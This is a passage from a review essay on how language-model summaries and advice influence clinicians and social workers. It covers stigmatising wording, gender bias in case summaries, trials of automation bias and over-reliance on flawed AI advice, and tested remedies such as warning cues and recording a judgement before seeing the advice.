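A slanted summary does harm only if it changes what somebody does, and there is experimental evidence that wording can change what doctors do. Huang and colleagues cite experiments by Goddu and colleagues (2018) and Sheth and colleagues (2025), which found that people who read stigmatising notes chose less aggressive treatment than people who read neutral ones. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* describes a similar effect from single terms: calling someone a "substance abuser" rather than a person with a "substance use disorder"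 worsens clinicians' attitudes and makes appropriate treatment less likely.

*Framing Family Risk in Child Protection* (2026) is a randomised vignette survey of 411 social workers that examines how the narrative framing of a case affects their view of a family's situation, its strengths and the risk to the children. Random allocation lets researchers attribute differences in the ratings to the framing. But social workers rating a vignette cannot visit the family or ask a colleague about them, and the survey measures assessments rather than decisions to intervene.

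Rickman's study examines Gemma's paired summaries but not the decisions people would make from them. A direct test of Rickman's concern would give the summaries to managers and ask how many hours of care each person should get. In the working paper, Rickman expects the summaries to matter most when the reader does not know the person, such as when a manager allocates cases or a social worker takes on a new one. Meeting the person should correct some of the first impression, but Rickman thinks it is optimistic to expect a meeting to correct all of it.

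### When the output becomes the next record

*Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* warns that once a stigmatising term is in a health record, staff can copy it into new notes and many later readers will see it. A model that summarises the file for each new reader can spread the term faster.

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested how text written by one model affects the next model that reads it. They used the records of 300 hospital patients from before AI documentation tools existed. In one test, a model rewrote a passage of the record and added a diagnosis that appeared nowhere else, worded as an open possibility. Another model then summarised the hospital stay. It repeated the added diagnosis in 25% of cases when the diagnosis often occurs with the patient's main illness, and in 16% when it rarely does. The rates for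 five other models ranged from 3% to 31%.

The summaries nearly always presented the diagnosis as possible rather than confirmed, and standard quality scores did not detect the problem. A clinician who reviewed 24 pairs of summaries judged that 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported. Seven of those 14 reappeared, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

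In another test, Liu and colleagues inserted model-written summaries of earlier notes into the records, which made the next summaries slightly but consistently worse. Having a model reword copied human notes without changing their content had no such effect, so the damage came from the summaries' content rather than their style.

Repeated summarising could also widen a small difference between groups. Suppose a council summarises each person's file at every yearly review, working from the previous summary, and the model drops a given health problem from 10% of women's summaries and 5% of men's each time. After one review, the problem remains in 90% of the women's files and 95% of the men's, a gap of five percentage points. After five reviews, if nobody puts it back, it remains in 0.9⁵ = 59% of the women's files and 0.95⁵ = 77% of the men's, a gap of 18 points. These figures are invented.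 A social worker who visits every year may well restore what the summary lost, so the risk is greatest when reviews are short or take place by telephone.

### Why removing names and gender is not enough

Hiding a person's identity from the model can reduce bias that the model itself adds. In *EQUITRIAGE*, removing the patient's name, age and gender cut Gemini-3-Flash's flip rate from 11.7% to 0.5%, close to its noise floor of 0.4%. The model's agreement with the hospital's triage ratings fell by only 2.3%.

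Hiding a person's gender does not correct a record that already describes men and women with the same needs differently. Suppose 100 men and 100 women all need help with washing. Staff wrote "unable to wash" about 80 of the men and 60 of the women, and "manages" about the rest. A model that is not given names or genders, and recommends help whenever the note contains "unable", will recommend it for 80 men and 60 women. A swap test would not detect this, because changing "he" to "she" in any of the notes leaves the recommendation the same. In Rickman's study, Llama 3 added no measurable gender bias, but if the social workers had described women's needs more mildly than the same needs in men, its summaries would have repeated that difference.

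Other details can also reveal a person's demographic identity. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that models respond to signs of identity in how a user writes, sometimes just the choice of a few words. Race, gender and age influenced the answers in all five areas tested, which included medical advice and government benefits. The study examined users' own questions, but case notes often quote the person directly and may contain similar cues. In their pain study, Young and Matthews cite research in which CVs still revealed demographic identity after researchers had removed the identifying details.

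Age may be another such cue. When Young and Matthews hid names and gender from DeepSeek but left age in, the woman's version still received the less urgent rating 1.25 times as often as the man's. When they also hid age, the ratio was 1.00. They attribute the difference to age, alone or combined with clinical details. The result is hard to interpret because the two versions of a case should be almost identical without names and gender.

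Rickman notes in the working paper that gender can be relevant to a case, and had to exclude records of domestic violence partly for this reason. A summary that omits who is afraid of whom could leave a social worker less able to protect the person at risk.

### The human alternative and tested remedies

People also write biased notes without a model, so a fair comparison sets the model's output against what staff would otherwise have written. In one group of emergency patients described in the pain study, 45% of the women and 56% of the men received an opioid, despite similar pain scores. A model that treated women and men alike would be an improvement.

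Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, compared 66,297 sections of notes drafted by AI scribes with the versions that clinicians signed. Terms from a list of stigmatising language appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the final versions. Clinicians removed at least one such term from 3,307 sections and added at least one to 5,453. Some matches are harmless uses of ordinary words. "Control", which doctors often use about blood pressure, accounts for about a third of the matches in the drafts. But clinicians also added "apparently" 853 times and "refused" 109 times, and these words are more likely to express doubt or blame. The results suggest that human review does not reliably remove stigmatising language, though the study did not include notes written without AI.

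A model that plays down women's pain affects every team that uses it. A social worker who does the same affects only one caseload, and a manager may notice that colleagues write differently. However, a council can test a model on thousands of paired records before buying it, which it can't do with a job applicant.

Some suppliers have tested their own models for bias. Abridge, which sells an AI scribe, describes in *looking for disparities in our ml models* how it compared one model's performance across groups defined by seven attributes, including race and gender. That model sorts parts of a doctor's conversation with a patient into the sections of a note. A good result would suggest that the sorting works about equally well across those groups, but it would not show whether the wording of a finished note differs between men and women.

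Newcastle's record lists inaccurate or unfair outcomes among its risks, particularly for people with strong accents. The safeguards it describes are a supplier-reported transcription accuracy of 98%, templates that the council helped to design, and checks by staff. It mentions no comparison between groups. According to DIGIT's account of the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews, councils' evaluations of transcription tools focus on efficiency rather than the effect on people who receive care.

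Instructions to the model have had mixed results. Huang and colleagues had the most affected model for each condition reason at length before deciding, which reduced the effect of stigmatising language but did not remove it. Asking the model to rewrite the note in neutral terms first worked less well. In *EQUITRIAGE*, asking models to reason step by step increased the flip rate in four of the five models and lowered agreement with the hospital's ratings in all five. Longer reasoning may reduce the effect of a hostile tone and still make triage worse, so a service would have to test the instruction on its own task.

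Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on the same records in Rickman's test, so choosing a different model made a larger difference than any of these instructions could be expected to make. Rickman has published the code with invented case notes, and according to Rickman's 2024 thesis, *Understanding adult social care using Large Language Models with administrative records*, the code also extends the analysis to ChatGPT. A council could therefore run the test on its own tool if the supplier allowed it. The supplier would also need to tell the council when the underlying model changes, because a result for one version may not hold for the next.

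## How fluent advice changes professional judgement in experiments

To find out what professionals do with a model's advice, researchers give many people the same written cases and randomly assign the advice each person receives. The advice is then the likely cause of any large difference in their answers. But the cases are artificial: they are short, somebody else has already gathered the facts, and no patient suffers if the answer is wrong. Nearly all the professionals studied have been doctors.

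### A trial of flawed advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested the effect of wrong advice in a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes for six invented cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside conventional reference sources. Half of the doctors got the recommendations as the model wrote them. For the other half, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

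The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), sets out the scoring. For each case, the doctors gave three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, a top diagnosis and up to three next steps. Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each came from.

| | Sound advice | Flawed advice | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
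| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases, although the advice contained errors in only three. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the flawed advice lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points in the cases where it appeared. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

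No group worked without AI, so the trial measures the harm of bad advice compared with good advice. It cannot show whether doctors do better with or without a model. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that no untrained doctors took part, so the trial also does not show that the training was useless. A later trial with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested warning cues as a remedy.

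Few services would keep a model that was badly wrong in half of its cases, so the average loss in practice should be smaller. But each bad recommendation could do more harm, because a doctor who sees an error only every few weeks has less reason to check and may have stopped.

### Doctors with and without a model

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues ran the best-known trial that included a group without a model, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as conventional sources, and the rest had only conventional sources. The groups scored almost the same, 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors with access either failed to get its best answers or did not use them.

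Later trials have been more favourable. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 doctors on five cases about managing a patient's care, again with GPT-4. In an earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, Qazi and colleagues had 58 doctors in Pakistan work with or without a model after training in AI. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave difficult kidney cases to 97 clinicians, most of them French kidney specialists, and showed about half of the clinicians suggestions from GPT-5.

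*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) used conditions closer to ordinary practice. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In a random selection of these, an assistant based on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

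| Trial | What the researchers scored | What the doctors without a model could use | Gain with a model, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Diagnostic reasoning | Conventional sources | 2 (−4 to 8) |
| *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* | Management plans | Conventional sources | 6.5 (2.7 to 10.2) |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Correct diagnosis among up to three | Nothing | 12.3 (2.7 to 22.6) |
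| Bentegeac and colleagues | Correct diagnosis among up to three | Nothing | 20.3 (unadjusted) |
| *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* | Diagnostic reasoning | Conventional sources | 27.5 (22.8 to 32.2) |

The two smallest gains do not conflict, since a true gain of 6.5 points lies within the interval that Goh and colleagues found. The Spanish and French trials probably overstate what a model adds in practice, because a doctor who is stuck can normally look things up. A lack of reference sources cannot explain the largest gain, because both groups in that trial had them. The doctors without a model scored only 42.6%, which left plenty of room for improvement. Training may also have contributed to the gain, but all the doctors had just been taught how to use a model, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the training from that of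 the model.

That 42.6% is also well below the 73.3% that doctors with flawed advice scored in the later Pakistani trial. This is weak evidence that flawed advice is better than none, because the doctors were different and the cases may have differed in difficulty, but it shows why the missing group without advice matters.

Less experienced doctors may benefit most from a model's support. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke care, found that this support raised the share of correct treatment decisions from 67% to 83% among junior specialists, and from 60% to 85% among doctors who were not stroke specialists. The gain for expert specialists was not statistically significant, because they had less room to improve.

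Some studies have no comparison group and only measure doctors before and after they see the advice. The kidney trial suggests that this can exaggerate the benefit. Doctors in the GPT-5 group named the right diagnosis in 25.4% of cases before seeing its suggestions and 57.5% afterwards, a rise of 32 points. But doctors who never saw suggestions scored 37.2%, so the difference between the groups was only about 20 points. Perhaps the GPT-5 group scored lower at first because those doctors knew help was coming and put in less effort, though chance could also explain some of the lower score. The same problem could affect *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, in which 42 doctors diagnosed the same 40 cases twice in one day, first without a model's help and then with it.

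### Taking right advice and refusing wrong advice

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured separately how often doctors followed correct advice and how often they rejected wrong advice. They asked 46 doctors who treat skin conditions to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After each answer, the doctor saw a model's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook, and could then change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

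In 171 decisions, the doctor was wrong at first and the model was right. The doctor switched to the right answer in 110 of these, or 64%. In another 48, the doctor was right and the model was wrong, and the doctor kept the right answer in 31, or 65%. The approximate gain from advice is therefore:

gain ≈ a × u − b × (1 − r)

Here a is the share of all decisions in which only the model is right, and u is how often doctors then take its advice. b is the share in which only the doctor is right, and r is how often doctors then keep their own answer. For the 736 decisions, the formula gives a gain of 0.232 × 0.643 − 0.065 × 0.354 = 0.126, or 12.6 points. The actual gain was 11.8 points because doctors also abandoned six right answers that the model had agreed with.

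The formula shows how much the benefit depends on the task. Suppose the same doctors, with the same habits, used the model for work in which the model alone was right in 10% of decisions and the doctor alone was right in 20%. Their accuracy would change by 0.10 × 0.643 − 0.20 × 0.354, a loss of about 0.7 percentage points. A service that adopts a model because it improved doctors' scores on skin questions cannot assume that the model will improve decisions about home care.

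Doctors in the kidney trial often rejected good advice. When they were wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, they corrected their answer in only 85 of 178 cases. GPT-5 alone found the right diagnosis 77.1% of the time, nearly 20 percentage points more often than the doctors it was helping. Only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a wrong suggestion, so under-reliance led to far more wrong answers than over-reliance did. The one in 69 is not comparable with the 17 of 48 in the skin study, because the 69 seem to include answers on which GPT-5 agreed with the doctor.

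A doctor who gives the same wrong answer as a model may have reached it independently. Cusacovich and colleagues could check for this because their assistant produced suggestions in every consultation, including those where the doctor could not see them. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 56% of consultations with the suggestion visible and 39% with it hidden. Most of the agreement therefore came from doctors making the same mistake independently. The remaining 17 percentage points may reflect over-reliance, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

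### Ease of reading

People may rely too much on language models because they take ease of reading as a sign of truth. In a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz, people were more likely to judge a simple statement true when its print colour made it easy to read. This habit is reasonable if familiar statements are both easier to take in and more often true. It works badly with language models because their mistakes are as easy to read as the rest of their text.

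Whether this affects professionals who use language models is uncertain. Sánchez calls the concern plausible but found no study that had tested it directly, and *Large language models in emergency medicine education* attributes similar warnings to viewpoint and survey papers. The trial of flawed advice, which NEJM Clinician introduces as a test of doctors' vulnerability to a "fluency trap", varied whether the advice was correct, not how well it read. A test of fluency would give doctors the same wrong recommendation in polished and clumsy wording.

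Professionals can rely too heavily on advice even when it is only a category, without a fluent argument to support it. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

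In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice but attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice lowered the doctors' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Part of the apparent effect of AI may therefore be the ordinary tendency to follow advice when unsure. Fluency could add to that tendency, but trials in which all the advice reads well can't measure how much.

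### Length, stated confidence and doubt

Steyvers and colleagues tested style more directly, with members of the public, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025). They showed participants a model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its default explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The researchers then changed the wording to express more doubt when the model's internal probabilities were lower. This brought participants' estimates closer to the model's real accuracy and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

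How a model expresses doubt may also affect whether people accept its answers. Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

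These results may not hold for professionals. A doctor can compare an answer with what they already know, so wording may matter less to them, at least on familiar problems. Expressions of doubt help only if they are more common in wrong answers than in right ones.

Studies that compare a model's advice with a human expert's cannot isolate style, because the content differs too. In its first experiment, *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) asked 100 members of the public how willing they would be to act on legal advice from ChatGPT or from British lawyers. It concluded that lay people favour the model's advice. They may have liked its style, or its answers may have been better.

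### Anchoring on the first answer

People who see an answer before forming their own view may stay too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. If anchoring affects professionals who use a model, their decisions should depend on whether they see its advice before or after making their own assessment. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested this with 70 American doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. One group could consult the model from the start. The other wrote down an assessment first, then received the model's analysis and a comparison of the two.

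Doctors who saw the model's answer before giving their own scored 85%, and those who saw it after a first attempt scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the advice first scored 8.9 points higher. Both groups did better than the 75% that the second group had scored before seeing the advice, though those doctors knew they would get another chance to answer.

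The result is reassuring only about good advice. The model alone scored about as well as the doctors did with its help, so doctors who were drawn towards its answers would usually have scored higher. To test whether anchoring does harm, researchers would have to show wrong advice to some doctors before they form a view and to others afterwards.

Doctors can also anchor on their own first answer. Goh and colleagues proposed this as one explanation for the small benefit in their trial, and it could also explain why doctors in the kidney trial rejected many correct suggestions, but neither trial tested it. Showing advice only after the professional has committed to a view might therefore protect against bad advice but make good advice easier to dismiss.

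A model's answer can also shift towards the professional's. Everett and colleagues instructed their model to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so. A social worker who types "I think this baby should come into care" along with the referral may get back a more fluent version of her own opinion and mistake it for an independent one. She can reduce this risk by leaving her view out of the first prompt.

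Real consultations may leave less room for anchoring than written cases do, because the doctor can question the patient. In a field trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could not reliably tell from a specialist's notes whether the specialist had received a chatbot's report. This is evidence that the specialists did not copy the reports wholesale, though the researchers could have missed a few suggestions that influenced the specialists' notes.

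### Explanations and citations

A language model can produce reasons for almost any answer, including a wrong one. Its explanation may help a professional notice a mistake, or may make the mistake more convincing. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In their experiment, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from brief descriptions and scans. One group received no advice, and the others received GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

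| Format of the advice | Gain over no advice, in points | Share of wrong diagnoses that doctors followed |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 5.0 (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 2.5 (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. For the list, participants counted as following a wrong diagnosis if they gave the one at the top.

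Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors judge whether the advice is right, but their figures only partly support this. Doctors followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a bare answer, so the reasoning did not help them catch more mistakes. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 91% of the time if the reasoning was also right and 94% if the reasoning contained errors. Doctors who were checking the steps closely should have followed the diagnosis less often when the reasoning contained errors.

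Part of the gain may come from more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a single answer. When the researchers looked only at cases where the two formats were equally right or wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant, although this restriction also removed many of the cases in which advice could make a difference.

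The list of five encouraged over-reliance the most. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so doctors stop considering what is missing from it. Similarly, a social worker who sees five sensible follow-up actions after a home visit may not notice that the list omits asking the grandmother about the key. The size of the difference between formats is uncertain, because each format gave a wrong leading diagnosis in only four to seven of the 20 cases, and these were not always the same cases.

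Citations had a stronger association with reliance in the skin study by Chanda and colleagues. The doctors judged whether each passage supported the model's answer before they decided whether to change their own:

| | Doctor saw support in a citation | Doctor saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the model's right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept their own right answer when the model was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

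Trusting a supported answer was sensible on average. When most of the doctors who rated a question saw support in at least one citation, the model was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% when they did not. Trust was misplaced when a cited passage covered the right disease or drug but did not establish the answer. Social workers could face the same problem if a model supported "not eligible" with a genuine paragraph of the Care Act guidance on washing that did not settle whether this woman's pain was significant.

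The figures on wrong advice come from only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. The doctors had also seen the model's answer before they rated the passages, so some may have found the answer convincing and then read the passage generously. In that case, the citation did not cause the change of mind.

### Less search for contrary facts

Advice can also do harm by stopping people from looking for other evidence. *Black Box Warning* quotes aviation research by Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to seek further information or to consider all the information they have. In medicine, some of the clearest evidence comes from an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, in which ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without prompts from an AI tool. Among cancers the tool missed, the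 median share that readers detected fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many errors, but it suggests that readers search less carefully where a tool has flagged nothing.

A summary that leaves something out, such as "washes independently" for the 83-year-old, could have the same effect, but no trial described here tested such omissions. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in the recommendations, and every doctor still had the full case to check them against.

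There is little sign in the timings that doctors rush when they use a model. Time per case did not differ statistically significantly in the trial by Goh and colleagues or in the first Pakistani trial. Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues (2026) report in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* that doctors with GPT-4 in the management trial took about two minutes longer per case. Consultations in the Spanish trial were 10.7% longer with the assistant. However, doctors can spend the extra time reading the model's answer instead of the patient's history. To find out, trials would need to record which parts of the case doctors looked at, as the eye-tracking study did.

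### Social workers

Randomised trials that give social workers a language model's advice and then score their decisions are hard to find, and there may be none yet. *Empowering Social Service with AI* (2025) worked with practitioners to design a tool, which can show what they want from one but not how it changes their judgement. *Better Together?* (2025) ran a randomised trial in child protection, in which staff saw risk scores for some households and not for others, but it did not test written advice. The trial does show that child protection services can take part in randomised research.

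The results from doctors apply only partly to social workers. The tendency to follow advice when unsure appears whether the advice is an image category, a written diagnosis or a human expert's opinion, so social workers probably share it. The size of any benefit is much harder to predict because it depends on how often the model is right when the professional is wrong, and no trial has measured this for decisions about care or protection.

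Measuring it would require an agreed right answer. The medical trials used cases with a known diagnosis or a marking scheme written by experts. In child welfare, past decisions are a doubtful standard. So are case notes, because organisational mandates and provincial policy shape what workers write, as Moon and colleagues point out.

Social workers also gather many of the facts themselves, and families may dispute those facts. In the trial of risk scores, a staff member read the scores aloud to the group discussing the referral. Such a group might catch a mistake that one person would miss, or its members might all defer to the same fluent summary. Experiments on doctors working alone cannot show which is more likely.

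A trial could begin with questions that have firmer answers, such as whether the facts in a written case meet the Care Act's eligibility test. Researchers could randomly assign social workers to receive no advice, sound advice or flawed advice, with both kinds of advice written in either a polished or a plain style. Comparing the groups would show whether advice helped overall, how much harm the errors did and whether social workers were less likely to reject errors in polished advice.

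## Ways of matching reliance to reliability that experiments have tested

A remedy for over-reliance can also make people reject good advice, so experiments need to measure both effects. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced the two measures that Chanda and colleagues used in the skin study. The first, u, is how often people correct an initial error when the advice is right, and the second, r, is how often they keep an initially right answer when the advice is wrong.

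Schemmer and colleagues call u "relative AI reliance" and r "relative self-reliance". Ideally, both would be 100%.

### A worked example

Suppose a social worker and a model each judge whether 100 applicants are eligible for care:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Social worker right at first** | 60 | 10 |
| **Social worker wrong at first** | 20 | 10 |

Alone, she is right in 70 cases and the model is right in 80. After seeing the advice, she corrects 15 of her 20 errors where the model was right, so u is 75%. She keeps only four of her ten right answers where the model was wrong, so r is 40%. If she never changes an answer that matches the model's, she finishes with 60 + 15 + 4 = 79 right answers.

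That is nine more than she scored alone, but one fewer than she would have scored by always deferring to the model. She overruled it nine times, correctly in four cases and wrongly in five. If she had picked the right side in every disagreement, she would have scored 90. In the other ten cases, neither she nor the model had the right answer.

Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the final result beats both the person alone and the model alone, so a result of 79 would not qualify. The doctors in the skin study also fell short of this standard, because with the model's help they did no better than the model alone.

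Both measures leave out the 70 cases in which the social worker and the model agree, because when their answers match, nobody can tell whether she relied on the model or on herself. But this also excludes the ten cases in which both are wrong, where the model's agreement may have stopped her from looking further.

Adding u and r shows roughly whether a person can tell good advice from bad. Someone who accepted 75% of contrary advice, whatever its quality, would have a u of 75% and an r of 25%, for a total of 100%. The social worker's total is 115%, and the skin doctors' was 129%. These totals are only a rough check because u and r come from different cases, which may differ in difficulty.

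In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and chose the reviews so that the software's advice was wrong half the time. Participants who saw only the advice had a u of 30% and an r of 72%. These add up to 102%, so they were barely better than chance at knowing when to follow the advice. Participants who also saw which words had influenced the software had a higher u, 39% (p = 0.05), and about the same r, 69%.

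*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a statistical foundation. It separates how often people follow advice from how well they can tell when to follow it, because mistakes in each cause separate losses. The distinction helps in choosing a remedy. Someone who follows advice too often may only need to know how often the model is wrong, while someone who overrules it in the wrong cases needs evidence about the particular recommendation.

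### The trial of warning cues

The team that ran the trial of flawed advice later tested both kinds of information together in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. Seventy-two doctors with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

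Doctors in the control group saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The others also saw a notice giving ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a percentage and a traffic light for each recommendation. According to the trial's registered plan, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself would each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average would set the colour. The light would be red if the average fell below ChatGPT's test accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

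The doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). Reviewers marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. The effect could be anywhere from trivial to large, but this is the most direct evidence that a warning can improve how doctors use a language model's advice.

The score covers all six cases, so if the cues helped only with the three flawed recommendations, the gain on those was about 15 points. Some of the overall gain may instead have come from doctors accepting sound advice more readily because the light was not red. Measuring u and r would distinguish between these explanations, but the doctors would have had to answer each case before seeing the recommendation.

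The trial also cannot separate the effect of the notice from that of the light. A single printed sentence about accuracy might work as well as running three models on every recommendation. To find out, researchers would need four groups: no cue, the notice alone, the light alone, and both. A fifth group could see random colours, to check whether any coloured signal makes doctors slow down and think.

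The wording of the notice may matter too. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) gave participants in a medical task the percentage of wrong recommendations, framed as either the system's accuracy or its risk of error. People followed fewer wrong suggestions when the message emphasised the risk. A notice worded "wrong in 10% of cases" may protect doctors better than one worded "right in 90%", though the trial's notice stated accuracy.

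A traffic light will also give more false alarms in ordinary use than in the trial. Suppose it turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. Then 89% of red lights are justified if half of the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, but only 30% are justified if 5% of the recommendations are wrong. A doctor who finds nothing wrong after seven in ten red lights may stop checking.

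### When the checking models share the mistake

The light works only if at least some of the checking models detect the error. In the trial, people planted the errors, so GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it had not made. When GPT-5.1 makes its own diagnostic mistake, the gap in its knowledge that caused the mistake may also cause it to rate the mistake highly.

Models from other companies can help check an adviser model's recommendations if they go wrong in different cases. Suppose the adviser makes 20 errors and two other models each miss a fifth of them. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the errors, or about one of the 20. But if eight of the errors arose because the case records left out an important fact, such as that a grandmother had taken over a baby's care, the other models will probably endorse all eight recommendations, because they work from the same records.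 In the Polish test of diagnosis, all five AI systems got the main diagnosis wrong in eight of 150 cases.

Averaging can also hide a useful disagreement. If ChatGPT's test accuracy is 85% and the three models' ratings are 100%, 100% and 60%, the average is 87% and the light is orange, just as it would be if all three ratings were 87%. A doctor might learn more from seeing that one model gave a much lower rating, and why.

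### Other ways to display uncertainty

A tool can also display the model's stated confidence or how often its answers agree when it is asked the same question several times. Agreement takes more computing to measure, but was the better guide to reliability in tests of small models.

Changing how a recommendation is presented according to the system's confidence may help more than showing that confidence as a number. In a review of earlier experiments, Schemmer and colleagues list one by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations that adapted to the system's confidence improved appropriate reliance, while fixed-format explanations worsened it. That system was not a language model, and the method depends on reasonably accurate confidence estimates.

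Readers could easily mistake a response that sounds cautious for a more careful one. Redelmeier (2025) added a sentence to the prompt that warned a GPT model about cognitive biases, and tested it on ten clinical cases. The responses were 50% longer and discussed biases more than 100 times as often, but the model's overall bias fell by only 6.9%.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Professionals can record their own judgment before reading the model's advice, which takes little effort and no new software. Everett and colleagues found similar overall scores among doctors who answered first and doctors who saw the model's analysis first. Doctors who answered first averaged 688 seconds per case and the others 631, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and was statistically significant.

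Having people answer before they see any advice also makes it possible to identify the cases in which the advice improved or worsened their answers. After these doctors saw the analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The doctors pasted their answers into the model along with the case, which weakened its value as a second opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's supposedly independent list of diagnoses included all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received them, and in 3% when it had not. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) found that models given a clinician's misleading reasoning performed worse than they did alone, and often repeated the harmful next steps in that reasoning. Telling a model not to mimic the clinician does not solve this, and may make the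 influence harder to detect.

People who already have a view can also put too much trust in advice that confirms it. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted AI triage recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when the recommendations matched their own judgement. The higher acceptance is expected, but the extra trust is more worrying because professionals may be least likely to check a wrong recommendation when they have made the same mistake.

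### Prompts that force reflection

Designers can make a tool interrupt quick acceptance of its recommendations with what psychologists call cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a rule that a doctor must name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. Software can hide a recommendation for 30 seconds or ask the user to type a reason it might be wrong.

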